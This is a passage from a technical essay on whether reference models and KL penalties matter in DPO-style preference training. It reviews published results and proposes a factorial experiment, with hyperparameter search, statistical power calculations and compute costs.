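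Checkable rewards aren't perfect either. In the GSM8K experiment, the policy could earn up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model focused too much on formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5B model trained without regularisation continued to improve on the easiest fifth of questions between steps 250 and 1,000, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. With the gradient penalty, it improved on both. The MATH experiment did not include a run with a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a reference model would have prevented the decline.

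### The strength of the starting model

The starting model can change the result even within one setup. A KL penalty towards a weak SFT model keeps the policy close to a model that its developers want to improve on. When the starting model has already had extensive training, moving away from it can improve the policy less and damage it more.

The online reset results fit this idea. The models with the weakest starting points, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Pythia 1B, gained about 16 points from moving the reference. Pythia 2.8B gained 8, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the strongest, lost half a point. But this is a small sample of four models, and the strongest had less room to improve. Each reward model also started from the corresponding SFT model, so stronger policies probably had more accurate rewards.

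Liu and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and changed the reference model in offline training. As references, they tried the stronger Mistral model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, and a Mistral model they had already trained with DPO. The table shows the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 across all betas, with the beta that produced it in brackets.

| Reference model | Its own score | Training Mistral 7B (7.57 at the start) | Training Tulu 2 7B (8.50 at the start) |
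|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | – | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| Mistral 7B already trained with DPO | 16.24 | 16.75 (1) | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (1) | 7.85 (1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1) |

Llama 3 70B is by far the strongest of these references, but Mistral did slightly worse with it than with its own SFT model as the reference. Tulu 2 got its best result with Llama 3 70B, though the 0.7-point gain is no larger than expected noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. Liu and colleagues call for better tools to measure this resemblance, since two successes and two failures can't establish what it consists of. The reference and the model being trained can use different tokenizers,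 because DPO uses only the reference's log-probability for each whole response.

The best betas support the idea that the reference term should have more weight when the reference model is good. The best beta was 0.01 or 0.02 with the weak SFT model as the reference, and 1 in all three cases where a stronger reference improved the score. An experimenter who uses a weak SFT model to test whether a reference is needed will therefore tend to find that a small beta works best, and may conclude that the reference term is nearly useless.

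Beta also has a different effect when the reference differs from the starting model, because DPO no longer starts by weighting all pairs equally. Suppose the starting policy's margin for a pair is −20 nats and beta is 1. If the reference's margin is −15, the logit is −5 and the pair's weight is 0.99. If the reference's margin is −25, the logit is 5 and the weight is 0.007. Using a stronger reference therefore also changes how much the policy learns from each pair, and part of the gain could come from this reweighting.

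Liu and colleagues varied the reference model without changing each policy's starting model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of the starting model. The maths scores after offline training are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B started well above Mistral-Base on GSM8K and lost about three times as many points, but Gemma 2 9B started higher still and lost none.

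## An experiment that would settle the question

Each experiment described so far controls for only some of the confounds. A single experiment could control for most of them in offline training, using about 11,000 GPU-hours per starting model. It needs equally tuned losses that differ only in the reference margin, runs that continue past the peak in quality, and enough repetition to detect a gap of 2 or 3 points.

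### Eight losses from one formula

The core of the design includes or omits the reference margin, length normalisation and the target margin in every combination. All eight losses follow from one formula for the logit:

$$\text{logit} = \beta\left[\left(\frac{\ell_w}{m_w} - \frac{\ell_l}{m_l}\right) - R\left(\frac{\ell_w^{\mathrm{ref}}}{m_w} - \frac{\ell_l^{\mathrm{ref}}}{m_l}\right)\right] - \gamma$$

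$R$ is 1 with the reference model and 0 without it. $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the two responses' token counts with length normalisation, and both are 1 without it. The target margin $\gamma$ is either tuned or zero.

| With the reference | Without the reference | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bare loss | The reference, with neither addition |
| DPO with length normalisation | SimPO without a target margin | The reference, given length normalisation |
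| DPO with a target margin | SimPO without length normalisation | The reference, given a target margin |
| DPO with both | SimPO | The reference, given both additions |

The usual comparison of DPO (top left of this table) with SimPO (bottom right) changes three things at once.

The average of the four contrasts estimates the overall effect of the reference, but the experimenter should also report each contrast separately because opposite effects partly cancel in the average. In the Mistral-Instruct results of Meng and colleagues, for example, one contrast shows a loss of 3.9 points and another shows a gain of 9.2, which average to a gain of about 2.7.

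Training with each of the eight losses should start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same pairs, and the full comparison should be run on at least two checkpoints. The two Mistral settings of Meng and colleagues differ in both the starting model and the source of the responses, so either could explain why the reference helped in one and hurt in the other. Training each starting model on both kinds of data would separate the two explanations. Doing this for the losses with length normalisation alone would be enough, since that is where the settings disagree.

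Storing the reference log-probabilities before training lets every arm use the same code and take the same training time and memory. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, where DPO ran the reference model throughout training, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than DPO.

### Four arms that keep part of the reference

If the reference margin helps, four more arms can show which part of its information matters. Each arm replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with another number and changes nothing else.

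| Arm | Replacement for the reference margin | If the arm scores as well as DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The average reference margin over all pairs | Differences between pairs don't matter, and a fixed margin can do the same job |
| Shuffled | The reference margin of another pair, chosen at random | The spread of margins may matter, but not which pair has which margin |
| Length only | A margin predicted from the two response lengths | The reference mainly corrects for length |
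| Different model | The margin under a stronger model with the same base | The reference doesn't have to be the starting model |

If the constant, shuffled and length-only arms all perform worse than DPO, the reference margin must contain information about individual pairs beyond length.

The constant arm is the bare loss with a target margin of beta times the average reference margin. This average can be negative, but Meng and colleagues searched only positive target margins, from 0.3 to 1.6, so the search in the main design should include negative values. For the length-only arm, the experimenter fits a straight line that predicts a response's reference log-probability from its token count. If the slope is −1 nat per token, this arm is the bare loss plus Park and colleagues' length penalty with $\alpha = \beta$.

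The shuffled arm may well do worse than an arm with no reference. The policy starts as the SFT model, so a pair's starting logit is beta times the difference between its true reference margin and the shuffled margin that replaces it. Suppose the true margins have a standard deviation of 20 nats and beta is 0.1.

| Arm | Standard deviation of the starting logits |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0 |
| Length only, if predictions correlate with true margins at 0.8 | 1.2 |
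| Constant | 2.0 |
| Shuffled | 2.8 |

Shuffling adds a second source of variation unrelated to the first, so a low score for this arm would show that wrong margins do harm, but not necessarily that the right ones help.

The experimenter can use the same calculation to check that the arms differ. With a beta of 0.01, the best value for DPO in Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs, these standard deviations shrink tenfold, and most pairs in every arm start with a weight near 0.50. Equal scores would then be weak evidence about the reference. Measuring the spread of margins before training takes only one pass through the data, so a team can choose a dataset where the margins are large enough to matter.

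### An equal search for every loss

The experiment tests 24 random settings for each of the 12 losses. Learning rates (from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$) and betas are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. If a tenth of a loss's range gives near-best results, 24 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one such setting.

The hyperparameter ranges have to be wider than those in published comparisons. Meng and colleagues list 12 combinations for DPO, from three betas and four learning rates, and 48 for SimPO. Their lowest beta for DPO was 0.01, but Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that 0.003 and 0.005 worked best for models of similar size on the same preference dataset. The beta range for SimPO was also too narrow. It ended at 2.5, but Meng and colleagues used a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3 when they retrained Llama-3-Instruct on better labels.

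| Losses | Range for beta | Best values in published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-style, with the reference margin or a replacement | 0.001 to 10 | 0.003 to 0.05, or 1 with a stronger reference |
| Bare loss, with or without a target margin | 0.001 to 1,000 | 100 |
| Any loss with length normalisation | 0.05 to 50 | 0.5 to 10 |

The experimenter picks the best setting on a separate set of prompts, so that luck on the final test prompts can't influence the choice. This step should also include the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues tuned the temperature on DPO models and used it for every method, but a loss that makes the policy's distribution sharper or flatter than DPO does may need a different temperature.

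To measure how easy each loss is to tune, the experimenter plots the expected best score against the number of trials $k$. With $N$ random settings ranked from worst to best on the selection prompts, and $s_{(i)}$ the test score of the setting at rank $i$, the expected score after choosing the best of $k$ is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, s_{(i)}.$$

Suppose loss A scores 19.5 at 12 of its 24 settings and 10 at the rest, while loss B scores 20 at two settings and 10 elsewhere. If the selection prompts rank the settings correctly, the expected best score after three trials is 18.5 for A and 12.4 for B. After all 24 trials, B is ahead by half a point. The winner of a single comparison would therefore depend on the number of trials, while the curves show both results.

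The width of the range affects these curves, because 24 draws cover the bare loss's six orders of magnitude more thinly than DPO's four. Repeating the calculation with only the settings near each loss's best beta would show how much of any difference in tuning effort comes from the chosen range.

### Training past the peak

Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs in preliminary experiments, then trained every method for one. The proposed experiment runs each loss at its best setting for four epochs, or about 1,880 steps on UltraFeedback with batches of 128. The learning rate stays constant after the warm-up, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run can stand in for the end of a shorter one. This wouldn't work if the rate decayed to zero, because a shorter run would already have finished its decay by that point.

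Saving checkpoints at steps 30, 60, 120, 240, 470, 940 and 1,880 would capture an early peak like the one Rafailov and colleagues saw in DPO runs with low betas. One extra run per loss, at three times the chosen learning rate, would test whether a small learning rate was acting as a hidden constraint.

At each checkpoint, the experimenter uses held-out prompts to measure chat quality, retained abilities such as written maths, and the reverse KL on the policy's own responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against KL for tuned losses, but each point is a finished run with a different beta, so the plots don't show how a single run develops. They also generated responses at a temperature of 0.9 from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which excludes much of the improbable text that a KL measurement should detect. The samples for KL should come from the full distribution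 at a temperature of 1.

The full curves of quality against KL matter more than any single checkpoint. If the policies trained with and without the reference follow the same curve, the reference only changes how fast training moves along it, and early stopping can replace it. If the curve with the reference is higher, the reference gives more quality for each nat of divergence. If the quality curves coincide but maths scores fall faster without the reference, the reference protects abilities that chat scores don't reflect.

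Two runs rarely have checkpoints at the same KL, so the experimenter has to interpolate. Interpolating on the square root of KL makes sense because quality is often smoother on that scale. If a policy scores 20% at 9 nats and 18% at 16, its estimated score at 12.25 nats, halfway between the square roots, is 19%.

### How small a gap the experiment can detect

Suppose a policy wins 20% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The standard error of its win rate is

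$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{805}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points.}$$

If we treat the scores of two such policies as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.0 points. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level, a real gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points. Near a win rate of 50%, the gap must be about 7.0 points. The true figures are somewhat lower because the judge outputs probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.2 points for SimPO's raw win rate of 20.8% on Mistral-Base.

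SimPO's length-controlled lead over the best competing method was 3.6 to 4.8 points in the four main settings. At a win rate of 20%, an unpaired test would detect gaps this large only 44% to 67% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because SimPO led in all four settings, although they share the same prompts.

A paired analysis compares the two policies prompt by prompt. Both tend to lose on prompts where the baseline's answer is especially good, so their scores are correlated, and taking the difference on each prompt removes this shared variation. With a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of an unpaired analysis.

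| Correlation between the policies' scores | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 means the two policies get different verdicts on 16% of prompts. Anyone who keeps the judge's verdict for each prompt can calculate the real correlation without further training.

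Pairing can't remove the variation between training runs. If $k$ seeds of each loss answer the same $n$ prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{2\tau^2}{k}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the losses, $\sigma^2$ is the random variation between answers to the same prompt, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of overall quality between seeds. More prompts reduce the first two terms, but only more seeds reduce the third. The table assumes that 16% of verdicts differ and that random variation between answers accounts for three quarters of this ($\omega^2 = 0.04$, $2\sigma^2 = 0.12$).

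| Seeds per loss | Gap needed if seeds vary by 1 point | Gap needed if seeds vary by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

If the experiment uses only one seed, a seed variation of 1 point cancels the whole benefit of pairing, but five seeds give a 91% chance of detecting a 3.6-point gap despite that variation. Averaging all four reference contrasts is more precise still, and can detect a 2.3-point effect if the reference affects each prompt similarly regardless of the additions.

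The true value of $\tau$ is unknown because most comparisons use one seed per configuration. A new seed changes little more than the order of the data, because every run starts from the same SFT weights. Repeating the SFT stage as well, as Ackermann and colleagues did, would show more of the real variation.

Using two starting models also helps show that a result generalizes. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones, they checked all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. The true split gave the largest difference, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. The reference contrasts come in matched pairs, so the corresponding test tries every combination of reversed and unreversed signs. With four contrasts there are only 16 combinations, and the p-value can't fall below 0.06. Two starting models provide eight contrasts and 256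 combinations, which allows a p-value as low as 0.004.

### Errors in length-controlled scores

All these calculations apply to raw win rates. A length-controlled score comes from a fitted regression, so it needs its own error estimate. Gorbatovski and colleagues list separate standard deviations for the two scores. In their comparison of DPO with ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO's standard deviation is 0.85 points for the length-controlled score and 1.18 for the raw one. For several losses on Mistral 7B, however, the standard deviation is 0.06 to 0.15 points for the length-controlled score and about 1.2 to 1.3 for the raw one.

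Such small values can hardly reflect the full uncertainty from 805 prompts. They may measure only how much the regression's predictions vary between prompts. If the regression predicted 20% for every prompt, that variation would be zero, even though the 20% estimate would still be uncertain.

A bootstrap avoids this problem. The experimenter draws 805 prompts at random with replacement, refits the regression for both policies on the same draw, and records the difference between their length-controlled scores. Repeating this 1,000 times, with seeds also drawn at random each time, gives an interval for the difference. The bootstrap requires no new answers or verdicts.

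### Rules for deciding

Removing the reference might lower the score in all four contrasts even if the best score doesn't depend on having one. SimPO could still match the best reference-based loss because its additions help more than the reference does. To test whether the best score requires a reference, the experimenter therefore has to compare two finalists chosen on the selection prompts, the best loss with a reference and the best without.

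The experimenter should publish rules like these before the first run. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but choosing them after seeing the results would make it possible to interpret almost any result as support for either side.

| Meaning of "need" | Reference needed if | Reference not needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Training collapses without it | All four reference-free losses give over 5% repetitive or meaningless answers, and some reference-based loss gives under 1% | Some reference-free loss gives under 1% |
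| The best score is lower without it | The reference-based finalist leads by at least 2 points, and the interval excludes zero | The whole interval for its lead is below 2 points |
| Other abilities suffer without it | At equal chat quality and KL, the reference-free finalist scores at least 3 points lower on some ability, and the interval excludes zero | The interval for every ability rules out a 3-point deficit |
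| Tuning is harder without it | Reference-free losses need over twice as many trials to come within 2 points of the best score | They need at most twice as many |

A result that meets neither condition is undecided. The rule for other abilities needs a correction for the number of tests, because if we test enough abilities, some gap will appear by chance.

Showing that two losses are about equal takes more data than finding a large gap. Suppose the finalists are equally good and scores vary by 1 point across seeds. With ten seeds each, the experiment has about a 70% chance of ruling out a 2-point deficit at the one-sided 5% level if it uses the usual 805 prompts, and a 95% chance if it uses 3,000. The length correction would need new difficulty estimates for the extra prompts, but the experiment's own models could supply them.

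These answers would apply only to offline training. RLHF would need a separate experiment on its KL penalty.

### What it would cost

Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 H100-hours, 8,454 on training and 3,395 on evaluation. For Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback, nine one-epoch runs took 169 hours to train and 86 to evaluate, or about 28 hours per run. This includes intermediate checkpoints and two AI judges that ran on the same hardware, so there are no fees for a commercial judge. At these rates, the full design would need about as much compute for each starting model as their whole study used.

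| Part | Runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 12 losses with 24 settings each | 288 | 4,350 |
| Long runs: 12 losses with five seeds each, and one at a higher learning rate | 72 | 6,100 |
| Five more seeds for each finalist | 10 | 850 |
| Total for one starting model | 370 | 11,300 |

The tuning estimate assumes that two thirds of the trials stop after 30% of an epoch, when the rankings already predict the final order fairly well. Without early stopping, tuning would take 8,200 hours. A second starting model brings the total to 22,600 hours, and training both models on both kinds of data, for the two losses with length normalisation alone, adds about 3,500. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the experiment with one starting model costs about $28,000. A real budget should be larger, because Mahadik and colleagues left failed jobs and SFT out of their count, and testing the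 finalists on more prompts would add evaluation time.

A much smaller version would vary only whether the loss uses a reference and whether it normalises for length, which gives four losses. With one starting model, 12 settings per loss and three seeds, it would take about 1,700 H100-hours. If seeds vary by 1 point, it could detect an average reference effect of 2.9 points. It could also show whether length normalisation reverses the effect, if the reversal is large. It couldn't explain what the reference contributes, and it wouldn't test the full version of SimPO.

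Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion one would halve the cost again. But in experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the best DPO settings at that size were among the worst for larger models, so the answer might not apply to larger models.

One part of the dispute can be tested without any training. Meng and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could sample responses from the SimPO and DPO policies and measure their reverse KL. This would show whether SimPO's KL is low on the responses it generates as well as on the chosen responses.

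### Is a full factorial test practical?

With three components, testing every combination takes fewer runs to reach a given precision than changing one component at a time. Suppose a team has 40 runs. If it spreads them over all eight losses, it can compare 20 runs with the reference model to 20 without, and the same 40 runs also measure the effects of the other two components. If it instead tests DPO and three versions with one change each, every comparison has only ten runs on each side, and the variance from training noise is twice as large. Testing every combination becomes less practical as components are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations, especially if every combination gets a full hyperparameter search.

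Testing only half of the combinations can be misleading. A common choice would be DPO alone, DPO with both additions, and two reference-free losses, each with a different one of the additions. Suppose the reference has no effect, and the two additions raise the score from 10 to 20 together but do nothing separately. The two DPO losses then average 15 and the two reference-free ones average 10, so the reference appears to add 5 points.

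A better way to save money is to leave out the control arms until the main contrasts show an effect worth explaining. That removes a third of the tuning and long runs.

Research teams have already run projects of this size. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, or about 15,600 hours, on A100s, an older and slower GPU. Much of that work would also have helped answer this question if the grid had included DPO with length normalisation.

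Other parts of the design already exist. Meng and colleagues published code along with results for six of the eight losses, and Liu and colleagues released the training scripts, checkpoints and data for their comparison of DPO with the bare loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues list the betas they tried for each loss, which helps set the ranges.

Mahadik and colleagues released scores for every saved checkpoint of their DPO runs, along with training times and code for simulating a hyperparameter search. A team could use these to check whether 24 trials are enough before renting any GPUs. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, methods that learn from earlier trials beat random search when the budget was large, but random search makes it easier to compare losses at every number of trials. The release doesn't include their SFT models, and retraining one takes about 30,000 steps, 65 times as many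 as a pass through UltraFeedback takes. A new study would do better to start from a public checkpoint, such as the Mistral 7B SFT model that Liu and colleagues used.
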